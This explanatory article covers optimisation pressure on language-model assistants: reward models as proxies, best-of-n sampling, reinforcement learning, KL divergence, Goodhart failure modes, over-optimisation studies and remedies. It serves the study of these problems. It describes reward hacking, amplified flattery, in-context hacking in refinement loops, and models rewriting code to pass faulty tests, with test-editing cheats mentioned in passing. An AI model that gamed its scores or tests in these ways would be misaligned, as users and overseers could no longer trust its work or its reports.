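# Optimisation pressure from training, run-time search and product testing

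## What is optimisation pressure, and why does it matter for a target like "be helpful"?

Optimisation pressure is how strongly a process favours outputs or models that score higher on some measure than those that would have occurred without the process. It matters most when the measure is only a stand-in for what people want. Suppose the developers of an assistant built on a language model want it to "be helpful". This target states what they want, but it creates no optimisation pressure by itself. No instrument measures how helpful an answer was, so a person who wants to know must check the answer with some care.

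Developers therefore replace the target with a number. In an April 2022 post, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, said it would like to optimise for questions such as "How helpful is this response?", but people need time to judge each case. It therefore trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people prefer, and optimises for the predicted preferences. The reward model's output is a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for the target. The share of users who return to a product within a week is a cruder proxy.

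A reward model's score can differ from what "be helpful" means for two reasons. First, labellers, the people who compare answers, sometimes choose the one that only appears to give them what they want. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) mention this problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* but leave it out of their experiments. Second, the reward model learns the labellers' choices imperfectly, from a limited sample. For these reasons, *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, an RLHF Book lecture on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy".

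A flawed proxy does no damage until someone acts on its scores. Optimisation pressure comes from a loop that proposes candidates, scores them with the proxy, and keeps the high scorers or makes them more common. A candidate can be an answer, a version of the model or a change to the product. The strength of the pressure is separate from the quality of the proxy. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) treats the proxy as a single component, the evaluator, and ties pressure to how aggressively a system searches for candidates that score well on it. An assistant that returns the best of a thousand answers applies far more pressure than one that returns the better of two, even if both use the same reward model.

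This loop acts on assistants in three places. In reinforcement learning, the model answers a prompt, a reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its responses) to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The current model generates the answers, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, so each update also changes the answers scored in the next round.

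Run-time search does not change the model's weights. In its simplest version, best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers to one question, the proxy scores them, and the user sees only the answer with the highest score.

Product iteration starts from finished models. In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to one of two versions and compares a metric such as retention, the share of users who come back after a given time. It then ships the version that did better. Here the candidate is a whole model or feature, and users' behaviour determines the score.

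### How far a process moves the answers

Measuring how much a process favours high scores requires knowing what would have happened without it. That baseline is the base distribution, which gives the probability of each candidate before any selection or further training. For an assistant, one could estimate it by asking the unfiltered model the same question many thousands of times and counting how often each answer appears.

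*Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes a filtering procedure that ranks the outputs of a base distribution and returns a random one from the top fraction. If that fraction is a fifth, each output in the top fifth becomes five times as likely as it was, and the probability of every other output drops to zero.

The usual measure of such a shift is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). With p₀ for the base distribution and p for the new one, it is

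KL = Σ p(x) · ln( p(x) / p₀(x) ),

where the sum runs over all answers x. In words: for each answer that the new process gives, take the logarithm of how much more likely that answer has become, and average. In the example the ratio is 5 for every surviving answer, so the average is ln 5 = 1.61. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. With base-2 logarithms the same shift comes to 2.32 bits, since one nat equals about 1.44 bits.

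According to OpenAI, keeping only the answers that fall in any given subset produces a KL divergence from the base distribution equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that distribution gave to the subset. Halving the fraction kept therefore adds one bit, or 0.69 nats, whatever the fraction was before. Best-of-n sampling has its own formula, which gives a value close to the divergence from keeping the top 1/n of answers.

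The KL divergence measures distance but not direction. Keeping the worst fifth of the answers gives a divergence of 1.61 nats, the same as keeping the best fifth. This is one reason researchers disagree about how to compare the pressure from different processes.

A small case from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows what the distance can do to quality. One prompt has three possible answers. The base model gives A and B 49% of the time each, and C only 2% of the time. Their true acceptability is 0.9 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.4 for C. The reward model's score mixes acceptability (weight 0.6) with a spurious feature (weight 0.4), and C has so much of the spurious feature that it scores highest, with A second and B last. The paper shifts probability smoothly towards high scores, but a plain cut-off on the same numbers makes the point with less algebra:

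| Answers kept | KL divergence | Average true acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0 | 0.74 |
| C and A | 0.67 nats | 0.88 |
| C only | 3.91 nats | 0.40 |

Light pressure removes the mediocre answer B, and the average user gains. Heavy pressure leaves only C, which was rare at the start. Anyone who checked the proxy on ordinary answers would have found it quite trustworthy, because A and B made up 98% of the output and the proxy scores the better of those two higher.

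### Four ways for the proxy to fail

Goodhart's law is usually quoted as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". "Target" there means the thing being maximised, which this section calls the proxy. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) divide such failures into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial effects. Gao and colleagues later discussed how all four apply to an assistant's answers.

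The regressional effect comes from noise. If the score equals true helpfulness plus random error, the top-ranked answer is probably both good and lucky. When helpfulness and noise are normally distributed, the expected gain in helpfulness is the gain in score multiplied by the share of the score's variance that comes from helpfulness. If helpfulness and noise vary equally, an answer that scores two points above average is expected to be only one point more helpful than average. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that this affects every inexact measure. The fault is mild because a higher score still means a more helpful answer on average. With noise of this kind, choosing higher-scoring answers improves expected helpfulness by less than the gain in score, but never reduces it.

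Falls in quality need a different explanation, and the most likely one is the extremal effect. Longer answers to hard questions tend to be better, up to some length. A reward model trained on answers of ordinary length can learn that longer is better without any examples of a five-page reply to a question about boiling an egg, and strong optimisation will find that reply. The link between length and quality in the training data breaks down at the extreme lengths that optimisation leads to. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives the same explanation more generally: strong optimisation moves a model towards outputs that were scarce in the evaluator's training data, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score. Gao and colleagues had already seen optimised models produce very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. They expect that the extremal effect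 explains most of the decline in their experiments, although they did not measure its share separately.

Length can also be a misleading measure when it doesn't itself make answers more informative. Suppose informative answers are longer only because they contain more facts. A model that learns to pad its sentences then raises its score without better informing the reader. This is the causal effect, which the two papers define differently. Manheim and Garrabrant limit it to interventions, where someone changes the thing being measured. They would not count picking the longest of several finished answers, and with good reason: the longer answers are still more often the informative ones, so picking them helps somewhat. Gao and colleagues use the term more loosely and include selection. The stricter definition is more useful for comparing a process that chooses among answers with one that changes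 how the model writes them.

The adversarial effect requires a second party with its own aims. A merchant who discovers that a reward model gives higher scores to firm recommendations could fill the web pages an assistant reads with firm recommendations of his product. The highest-scoring answer would then be the one that serves the merchant. The second party may also be the model itself, if it is capable enough to manipulate its own score. Gao and colleagues judged the GPT-3-series models in their 2022 experiments too weak to do this, and they warned that the regularities they had found might break down with models capable of it.

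### Selection and control

Some kinds of optimisation fit the description of proposing, scoring and keeping better than others. In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski distinguishes two clusters, selection and control. A selection process can construct an option, get feedback on it, discard it and construct another, and only the final choice counts. A control process has only one path. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which corrects its course from sensor readings as it flies but cannot compare that flight with alternatives. A later essay, *Control vs Selection*, illustrates selection with a device that can teleport its owner to any point in space and back, so that the owner can inspect one place after another until they find the target.

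Many systems combine selection and control. A thermostat is only a controller. A chess program also looks like a controller from outside, because it plays one real game in which every move counts, but before each move it searches through many possible games. An assistant that drafts sixteen replies and sends the best one combines the two in the same way. It selects among the drafts, and the fifteen it discards have no effect on the conversation. It is also a controller, because the reply it sends changes what the user writes next and can't be taken back.

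Optimisation is easier to measure in selection than in control, because one can count the options and compare the chosen one with a random draw from a base distribution. In control, one has to imagine the paths not taken, and Demski notes that it is then much less clear what an unoptimised baseline would be.

Product testing has features of both selection and control. A company that compares two versions of an assistant is selecting. But Demski classes the multi-armed bandit problem, in which someone chooses repeatedly among options with uncertain payoffs, as control, because every trial brings a real gain or loss. An A/B test also brings real gains or losses to the people in it, who use whichever version they receive while the company decides between the two.

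Demski does not claim to have a formal definition. Natural selection is a difficult case because it is clearly selection, yet it runs "live" as control does. He also considers whether "selection" and "control" describe ways of analysing a system more than kinds of system, and he concludes that he is still somewhat confused. These doubts matter little here, because we can still ask whether a given process discards its failures before anyone encounters them.

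### More pressure, better answers, up to a point

Developers apply optimisation pressure because it works. WebGPT was a version of GPT-3 that used a web browser to answer questions. OpenAI found that people liked its answers significantly more when it returned the best of just four. In other settings, such as summarising text, the company's reinforcement learning could typically move a model about 10 nats from its base distribution before the true objective began to fall. Keeping only one answer in 22,000 would move it equally far.

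Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judges and treated its output, the gold score, as the measure of true quality. They trained smaller reward models on its labels to serve as proxies. When they optimised against these proxies, through either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, the gold score first rose and later fell. This later stage, in which the proxy score still climbs while true quality declines, is called over-optimisation. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* reports that optimising an imperfect proxy often leads to such a turning point across a wide range of environments and reward functions.

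The RLHF Book lecture's claim that optimising a proxy hard enough "always breaks it" is too strong as a general law, though it often holds. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) examines what happens under very strong pressure when the proxy equals the true goal plus an error. The outcome depends on the tails of the two distributions, meaning how readily each produces extreme values. If the goal has the heavier tail, more optimisation keeps helping. As the error's tail gets heavier relative to the goal's, further optimisation first stops helping and then does harm.

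An assistant's very highest scores could come from exceptionally helpful answers or from answers that the reward model overrates. There is some reason to fear the second, because an answer to a plain question can only be so helpful, while a reward model's errors on strange inputs have no obvious limit.

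## What does picking the best of several answers do to a target?

Best-of-n sampling draws n independent answers to a question and returns the one with the highest proxy score. That score can stand for correctness, politeness or, as at the chatbot company Chai, engagement. The method needs no training, but the model has to write n times as much per question.

Picking the best of n answers depends only on the order of their scores, so the same answer would win if a reward model doubled every score. We can therefore describe an answer by its percentile u, the share of the base model's answers that score below it. A single draw is equally likely to land at any percentile, so its density is 1 everywhere. The best of n draws lies below u only if all n draws do, which has probability uⁿ. Differentiating gives the density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so selection multiplies an answer's original probability by n·uⁿ⁻¹.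 Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, write the distribution in this form. With four draws, a median answer becomes half as likely as before, an answer at the 90th percentile 2.9 times as likely, and the best answer four times as likely.

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor over the answers that win, which is ln n plus (n − 1) times the winner's average ln u. That average is

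∫ ln u · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du = −1/n,

with u running from 0 to 1, and so

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

| Draws (n) | KL divergence | Chance that the chosen answer outscores a fresh draw |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 nats | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 nats | 94% |
| 64 | 3.17 nats | 98% |

The last column is n/(n + 1), because a fresh draw has one chance in n + 1 of being the best of all n + 1 answers. Lin Gui and colleagues show that, at the same KL divergence, the best possible reweighting of the model's answers wins less than one percentage point more often than best-of-n at n = 2, and the difference shrinks as n grows. But the same score both picks the answer and determines which answer wins, so if it is a bad stand-in for helpfulness, best-of-n is nearly optimal for that score rather than for helpfulness.

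The divergence grows slowly with the number of drafts. Going from 16 drafts to 64 takes four times the compute and adds about 1.3 nats. Reaching 10 nats would take around 60,000 drafts. OpenAI therefore considers the method suitable only for small amounts of optimisation, where it achieves more per nat than reinforcement learning does.

### Where the formula overstates the shift

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is in general only an upper bound. OpenAI gave it as exact, and much of the later literature repeated it, but the derivation assumes that the model never writes the same answer twice.

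Their counterexample is a model that gives one of two answers with equal probability. Best-of-n returns the better one with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ. This at most doubles the better answer's probability, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 3.17 nats for n = 64.

The formula's error depends on how likely the model is to repeat an answer. It is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the model's most likely answer. If no particular wording has more than a one-in-a-million chance, the formula for n = 64 is off by at most 0.008 nats. Long replies will often meet this condition, but one-word replies won't. The error grows without limit once n times the probability of the top-scoring answer is well above 1, because the model then keeps drawing the same answer. Beirami and colleagues offer a better estimate that uses the base model's probability for the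 chosen answer. They conjecture, but have not proved, that on average this estimate is never below the true divergence.

The formula therefore gives an upper bound. This bound doesn't depend on how good the reward model is, so at n = 64 it is 3.17 nats for both a good reward model and a useless one, provided that each ranks the answers in a fixed order.

### The factor-n limit

Take any class of answers, such as those that flatter the user, and let q be the probability that a single draw belongs to it. The chosen answer is one of the n drafts. If the chosen answer belongs to the class, at least one draft does, and the probability of that is

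1 − (1 − q)ⁿ ≤ n·q.

The inequality holds because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. The chosen answer can be in the class only if at least one of the n drafts is, so the probability that it is in the class is at most n times the original probability. The proof requires no assumption about the proxy, so the limit would hold even if someone who wanted to harm the user read all the drafts and picked the worst.

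Suppose the proxy always scores flattering answers highest, and search picks the best of 16 answers. If 10% of the base model's answers flatter, 81% of the delivered ones will. If one in a thousand flatters, the share rises to 1.6%. If one in a billion does, the share rises only to about one in 60 million. Search amplifies what the model already produces and can make a common habit nearly universal, but it cannot reach answers the model practically never produces.

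The limit applies to each question, so it is less reassuring for a large service. If a service handles a hundred million questions a day, a kind of answer that occurs once in a million times will appear 100 times a day without selection and up to 1,600 times with n = 16.

The same inequality limits how much search can help. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) points out that the accuracy of best-of-n can't exceed the rate at which at least one of the model's n answers is correct, whatever reward model is used. In the paper's tests, a weaker model that often produced no correct answer when n was small kept improving as n grew, while a stronger model levelled off early.

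The inequality also shows how a fault can stay hidden when n is small. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) consider a reward model that goes wrong only in the top fraction δ of its scores. With n draws, the fault can change average quality by at most n·δ times the full range of quality. A fault confined to the top 0.1% of scores lowers average quality by at most 1% of the range at n = 10, but at n = 1,000 the chosen answer comes from that top 0.1% most of the time.

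### When more drafts make the answer worse

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) define over-optimisation for this kind of selection in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. Their definition applies to selection methods with one adjustable parameter, such as n, where raising the parameter raises both the average proxy score and the KL divergence. Inference-time reward hacking occurs if there is a value of the parameter beyond which average true quality stays lower than it was at that value, while the proxy score and the divergence keep rising. They call the largest such value the hacking threshold. They compare the problem to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated the item's worth. Similarly, the reward model has probably overrated the top-scoring draft.

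In their first experiment, they generated 60,000 answers to a single prompt with Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, and scored them with a reward model of the same size. They defined true quality to equal this proxy score except at the very top, where it fell as the score rose. Average true quality rose with n at first and then collapsed. This shows that a fault in a thin slice of answers is enough to make true quality collapse, but it can't show how common such faults are, because they built this one in.

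In the second experiment, the faults arose on their own during training. The gold score came from AlpacaRM, a published reward model. Khalaf and colleagues trained much smaller proxies on its preferences, using between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons, and in some runs they corrupted a quarter of the labels. They then used each proxy to choose among 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. In some runs, the gold score rose and then fell. In others, selecting by the proxy lowered the gold score from the start, so the best policy was not to select at all.

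Their main theorem, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", is that as n grows, average true quality either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once, so it need not fall. They state this for any bounded measure of quality, but it is false for some of them. Cheng Gui and colleagues prove a weaker result. The best-of-n curve can turn more than once, but no more often than a plot of answers' true quality against their score percentile. Suppose true quality is 0 for the bottom 30% of scores, 1 from there to the 90th percentile, 0.5 up to the 99.9th, and 0.9 above that. Average quality is then 0.65 with one draw, 0.84 with three, 0.52 with fifty and 0.90 with five thousand. Someone who tested only one draw and fifty would conclude that selection lowers quality.

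Cheng Gui and colleagues find that whether the highest-scoring answers are good depends on the tail of the reward model's errors, when those errors are independent of quality and quality has an upper limit. Each draft's score combines its quality with the reward model's error, so a good answer needs less error in its favour to reach a given score than a bad one does. If the errors follow a normal distribution, each further unit of error reduces the probability by a larger factor than the last. The good answer's advantage therefore keeps growing at higher scores, and so does the benefit of increasing n, the number of drafts. In a Laplace distribution, each further unit reduces the probability by the same factor, so the advantage stops growing and quality levels off. In a heavy-tailed distribution such as Student's t, a slightly larger extreme error is almost as likely as a smaller one. For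 very large n, the highest score then carries no information about quality, and the selected answer is no better than a random draft.

Picking the answer with the highest proxy score can be worse than picking one at random. If the proxy's errors are largest for bad answers, bad answers get the highest scores even when the errors are normally distributed. In one such simulation, quality declined although the proxy's rank accuracy was 0.83.

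Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat tasks with right and wrong answers as a race between two groups. The user gets a correct answer only if the best-scoring correct draft outscores the best-scoring wrong one. Suppose the scores in each group follow a normal distribution, with means μ_c and μ_w for correct and wrong answers and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. If correct answers have the higher mean and wrong answers the wider spread, selection helps at first and later does harm. The highest wrong score catches up with the highest correct one at roughly

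n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ).

The crossover is very sensitive to the spreads. With means one point apart, it falls near 23 drafts if the spreads differ by 0.4, near 260 if they differ by 0.3, and near 3,000 if they differ by 0.25. Choosing n from the formula therefore requires good estimates of both spreads.

The same analysis shows a gap in how developers test reward models. They commonly count how often the model scores the better of two answers higher. That figure is enough to tell whether picking from two answers is better than taking one. But the result of picking from many answers depends on the highest scores, which contribute little to an average over ordinary pairs.

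The two 2026 papers give different impressions of how often quality falls in practice. Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem and a model. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers were often more widely spread, and the team suggests that reward hacking is frequent. Cheng Gui and colleagues found it rare. They examined 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers per question. The top-scoring eighth of answers was worse than average in only 6 of the 65 combinations of reward model and task, all of which involved writing code. The failure could still be severe when it occurred. With the reward model Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at two answers and had fallen by 5.9 percentage points at 32. Three other reward models lowered accuracy from the second answer on, including Nemotron-340B, so even a large reward model could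 fail this way.

These findings are compatible. A wider spread among wrong answers predicts a decline at some n, but that n may be far above 32, or more than a company would pay for. Across the 65 combinations, the ordinary pairwise test flagged the cases that needed a lower n about as well as the new statistic that Cheng Gui and colleagues had designed for this. They also prove that a test with a given number of answers can never rule out a decline at a larger number.

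### Remedies

The simplest remedy is a smaller n. Yano and colleagues propose a way to choose it without knowing which answers are right. After at least 32 drafts, their program fits two bell curves to the scores, treating the one with the higher average as the correct answers and the other as the wrong answers. It stops if the wrong-answer curve is wider and n has passed the estimated crossover. On problems where quality would otherwise have fallen, this improved accuracy and saved computation. The method assumes that correct answers score higher on average, so it would fail on problems where the reward model systematically gives mistakes higher scores.

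Soft best-of-n chooses among the drafts less greedily than ordinary best-of-n. It returns draft i with probability proportional to exp(λ · scoreᵢ). At λ = 0 every draft is equally likely, which is the same as sampling from the base model. As λ grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. With λ = 5 and four drafts that score 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the top draft is returned 56% of the time, the next one 34%, and one of the other two the rest of the time.

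Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, bound the divergence that this produces. If the scores are percentiles between 0 and 1, it is at most

ln( n / (1 + (n − 1)·e^(−λ)) ),

which is never more than λ. With λ = 2, the answers cannot move more than 2 nats from the base distribution even if the model writes a million drafts. In ordinary best-of-n, more drafts always mean more pressure, unless the model has begun to repeat itself. Aminian and colleagues also explain why the softer rule helps most when the proxy is poor. Their guarantee depends on a weighted average of the proxy's squared errors. At λ = 0 this is the plain average, and as λ grows it approaches the proxy's single worst error. A reward model that is decent on average and terrible on a few strange answers is much safer with a small λ.

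Khalaf and colleagues tested soft best-of-n in their artificial case. When the proxy was wrong on only the top 5% of answers, a well-chosen λ gave 10% more true quality than ordinary best-of-n when n was about 50 or more. They also propose Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of drafts (one plus a Poisson variable) and returns the highest-scoring one. For a given average proxy score, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the theoretical minimum, and it has one setting to tune instead of soft best-of-n's two.

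Khalaf and colleagues' other proposal, HedgeTune, uses a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores to find the setting at which a further increase would bring no more true quality. Its weakness is that it needs true scores. They suggest getting these from a stronger reward model or from a language model acting as judge, but these are proxies too, so the method would guard against the first proxy's faults while still being exposed to those of the second.

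Other remedies try to recognise the suspicious drafts. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs cases in which the loss from best-of-n grows at least in proportion to the reward model's error times the square root of n. Its remedy keeps the selected answers close to the base distribution as a whole. According to *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026), this remedy stops the decline but is so conservative that it struggles to beat ordinary best-of-n with a well-chosen n.

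Yu, Wu and Block penalise individual drafts instead. They train a small second network to predict the reward model's internal representation of an answer at one layer, using ordinary answers from the base model without quality labels. The network's prediction error is much larger for unusual kinds of answer than for familiar ones. At run time, they subtract a multiple of this error from the reward model's score and return the draft with the highest result. They call the method caution because it reverses curiosity, a technique that rewards a learning agent for reaching situations it predicts badly.

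They tested it with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, and up to 512 drafts per question. The second network saw only answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each cell below gives accuracy at the best n, followed by accuracy at n = 512:

| Test | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both (caution) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 81.3% → 80.3% | 82.6% → 81.1% |
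| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% → 8.5% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 12.3% → 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3% → 1.7% | 22.9% → 22.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

On GSM8K, caution removes most of the decline, but accuracy still slips by 1.5 points, although the paper claims steady improvement with n. In one example of how caution works, the reward model ranked a wordy, wrong draft first among 1,000 answers to a problem about loads of laundry. The draft ignored the required answer format, and the penalty moved it down to 996th place.

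The results of the other two tests are less favourable to reward models. Choosing the most ordinary-looking draft, without judging its quality, beat every method that used the reward model's score. On BigBench-Hard, using the reward model to choose from 512 drafts gave an accuracy of 1.7%. Yu and colleagues attribute this to superficial features that dominate the model's scores on problems much harder than its training data.

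The penalty applies to all unusual answers, including unusually good ones. This drawback may not show up in tests on school mathematics, because right answers to simple sums tend to look alike. A helpful answer to a question about a failing marriage may be unlike anything in the training data, but Yu and colleagues tested only problems with a definite solution.

### Search that feeds on its own results

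Many systems show the model its earlier attempt with feedback and ask it to try again, so the drafts are no longer independent. In Self-Refine, as *ATLAS* (2026) describes it, the model writes a draft, a separate model call criticises it, and another revises it using all earlier drafts and criticisms. The loop ends when the critic approves the draft or the budget runs out. A coding agent works in much the same way, but its feedback comes from running the tests.

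Such loops can exploit a faulty score without any change to the model's weights. *COBALT* (2026) calls this in-context reward hacking and traces it to several 2024 papers, including *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, by Alexander Pan and colleagues, and *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, by Jane Pan and colleagues. Another of these papers, *Honesty to Subterfuge*, argues that feedback within the context can make even honest models exploit their reward, as they follow vague or mistaken feedback step by step away from the behaviour they learned in training.

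The factor-n limit does not protect against this, because each round starts from the winner of the last. Suppose a reviewer gives higher marks to more confident wording, and each revision has a 10% chance of being bolder than the draft before it. Without selection, the probability of ten bolder revisions in a row is one in ten billion. If the assistant writes 16 revisions in every round and keeps the boldest, each round succeeds with probability 81%, and all ten succeed with probability 13%. This takes 160 revisions. If the assistant instead made 160 separate chains of ten unselected revisions and picked one chain at the end, it would need 1,600 revisions, and the limit would keep the probability below one in 60 million.

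One round of best-of-n multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most n, so k rounds can multiply the probability of a whole sequence by up to nᵏ. With forty drafts, the maximum factor is 40 if they are all in one round, but about a million (4¹⁰) if they are split into ten rounds of four.

Feedback loosens the limit in another way, even if the model writes only one revision per round. A critic's remark or an error message becomes part of the prompt, and the model may then give answers that it would practically never have given to the original question. The base distribution has moved, and counting drafts does not measure how far. This shift is also why such loops are useful. A programmer's assistant that reads "division by zero on line 12" can write a fix that it might not have found in a thousand blind attempts, but a wrong message leads it to write a wrong program by the same mechanism.

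*COBALT* tested this by giving models incorrect test cases as feedback on their code. The models could change only their own programs, not the tests or the scoring script, which models can edit in some other studies of cheating. Even the latest models in early 2026 often changed their code to satisfy the faulty tests. The target was a correct program and the tests were a proxy for it, so these changes raised the score while making the program worse. This is true even if a programmer who trusted the tests would have done the same, and even if the fault lies with whoever wrote them.

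Errors are harder to see when the feedback comes from another language model. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) cites findings that models rarely correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that repeatedly refining mathematical solutions can lead to plausible but wrong ones. It proposes training a better verifier. Another proposal is to keep possible errors out of the text the model receives in the next round.

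Many deployed loops may apply little pressure. *ATLAS* reports that Self-Refine's critic often accepts the first draft, so the loop ends after one round of feedback on most questions. A lenient critic corrects little but also gives the model little to exploit. The danger grows with the number of rounds, especially when attempts have effects outside the conversation. For example, an agent that emails someone and tries a different approach after reading the reply can't undo the effects of the first email.

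Some recent systems also train the model during the search. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes TTT-Discover, which works on a single scientific or engineering problem and updates the model's weights from its attempts, giving priority to those that score highly. Alpha-RTL does the same for chip designs, using feedback from design software. When no such feedback is available, other systems sample many answers and reward agreement with the majority, which leaves them vulnerable to errors that most of the samples share. These systems then train the model to repeat those errors, whereas best-of-n may return one but doesn't change the model.

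## How does pressure from reinforcement learning differ from pressure from search?

Search starts from the same model every time, while reinforcement learning starts each round from the model the previous round produced. Gains from reinforcement learning therefore accumulate, and behaviour that was rare at the start can become common.

As a simplified example, suppose the amount of flattery in an assistant's answers follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the proxy gives higher scores to more flattering answers. The best of 16 drafts then averages 1.8 standard deviations above the mean. Now suppose that each round of training raises the mean by half a standard deviation without changing the spread. After twelve rounds the mean is 6, a level that the original model would have exceeded about once in a billion answers. Search would need several hundred million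 drafts per question to reach that level. Training doesn't depend on sampling such a rare answer, because each round needs only answers a little more flattering than the current average, and the model produces plenty of those.

The KL divergence also grows differently. Moving a normal distribution of this kind by m standard deviations gives a divergence of m²/2, which is 4.5 nats after six rounds and 18 nats after twelve. Doubling the number of rounds quadruples the divergence, whereas doubling the number of drafts in best-of-n adds at most 0.69 nats. Gao and colleagues found that the divergence in real training runs grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

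A developer can also train a model to imitate its own best-of-n answers, so that it no longer needs the extra drafts. If the developer repeats this k times, each time drawing the drafts from the latest imitator, the limit rises from a factor of n to nᵏ, even with perfect imitation. As in repeated revision, this happens because each round starts from the result of the last, which here is carried forward in the updated weights.

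Training also changes answers to questions that nobody scored, because the same weights produce all of them. A model rewarded for agreeing with users about politics may become more likely to agree with them about their business plans. Best-of-n selects an answer to each question separately, and its effect ends when the developer switches it off.

How varied a model's answers remain after reinforcement learning depends on how the training uses the scores. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes research on tasks with checkable answers. Reinforcing correct answers concentrated the model on a few of them, while penalising wrong answers spread the probability they lost over the alternatives and left the model more able to explore.

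### Gao's experiment

Most later work on this comparison builds on the 2022 experiment by Gao and colleagues. A 6-billion-parameter gold model stood in for human judges. It scored pairs of answers and always marked the higher-scoring one as better. The team collected 100,000 comparisons, kept a tenth for testing, and used the rest to train proxies of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The answers usually came from a GPT-3-series model with 1.2 billion parameters, already trained on human demonstrations to follow instructions.

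The team optimised against each proxy with best-of-n and with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that makes many small updates. They measured the distance from the starting model as d, the square root of the KL divergence, and set the average gold score of the starting model to zero. Two formulas described how the average gold score R changed with distance:

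Search: R = d(α − βd)

Training: R = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β differ by method and proxy. Roughly, α measures how fast quality improves with distance, and β measures how fast that improvement shrinks.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For search, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/2β and its height is α²/4β. For training, the slope is α − β ln d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1) and its height is β·exp(α/β − 1).

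The formulas imply that going past the peak loses more of the gain in search than in training. At x times the peak distance, search keeps x(2 − x) of its best gain and training x(1 − ln x). At twice the peak distance, search has lost the whole gain, while training has 61% of it left. But the best stopping point is harder to predict for training, because it depends exponentially on α/β. If that ratio rises from 2.5 to 3, the peak for training moves from 20 nats to 55. The same proportional rise raises the peak for search by only 44%, measured in nats.

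The search formula passed a stricter test than the training formula. Gao and colleagues chose it after seeing results for up to 1,000 drafts (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 drafts (about 10 nats). The training formula can't be right for very small distances, because its slope is infinite at zero. They kept it because the alternatives with a finite slope extrapolated worse.

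Larger proxies had a smaller β, so quality declined later and more slowly. In reinforcement learning, α was almost the same for every size of proxy. Gao and colleagues attribute β mostly to the extremal effect, in which the proxy fails on answers unlike its training data, so they interpret the fall in β as a steady gain in robustness as proxies get larger. Training them on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. A larger answering model, with 6 billion parameters, gained less from optimisation than the smaller one, but its quality peaked at almost the same divergence.

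The curves are averages over many prompts, and single prompts can look different. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the top-scoring answer with 10 drafts was "A sponge". With 100 to 1,000 drafts it was a sentence about tornadoes, whose gold score was below zero. With 30,000 it was a sentence about potholes, whose gold score was 0.55, higher than the sponge's 0.48. So the gold model can be wrong too, which limits what we can learn about real helpfulness from the experiment.

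### Not all nats are equal

Training needed far more KL divergence than search, both to improve the gold score and to make it decline. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL works well for comparing the amount of optimisation between runs of one method, but poorly between methods. A change unrelated to the score can raise KL without affecting quality, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially.

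Suppose a model begins half its answers with "Certainly" and half with "Sure", and training makes it always begin with "Certainly". Its divergence from the original model is 0.69 nats, slightly more than picking the best of four drafts would produce, but the change doesn't help any user. Small changes also add up over a long answer, because its total divergence is the sum of the average divergences at each word. At 0.05 nats per word, a 400-word answer reaches 20 nats. Best-of-n would need more than a billion drafts to reach the same divergence, and all of it would come from selecting for higher scores.

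When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, but not identical. Training initially needed a larger rise in proxy score than search did for the same gain in gold score, but its gold score later peaked higher. A developer who stopped each method at its best point would have preferred the trained model in this experiment, despite its greater KL divergence.

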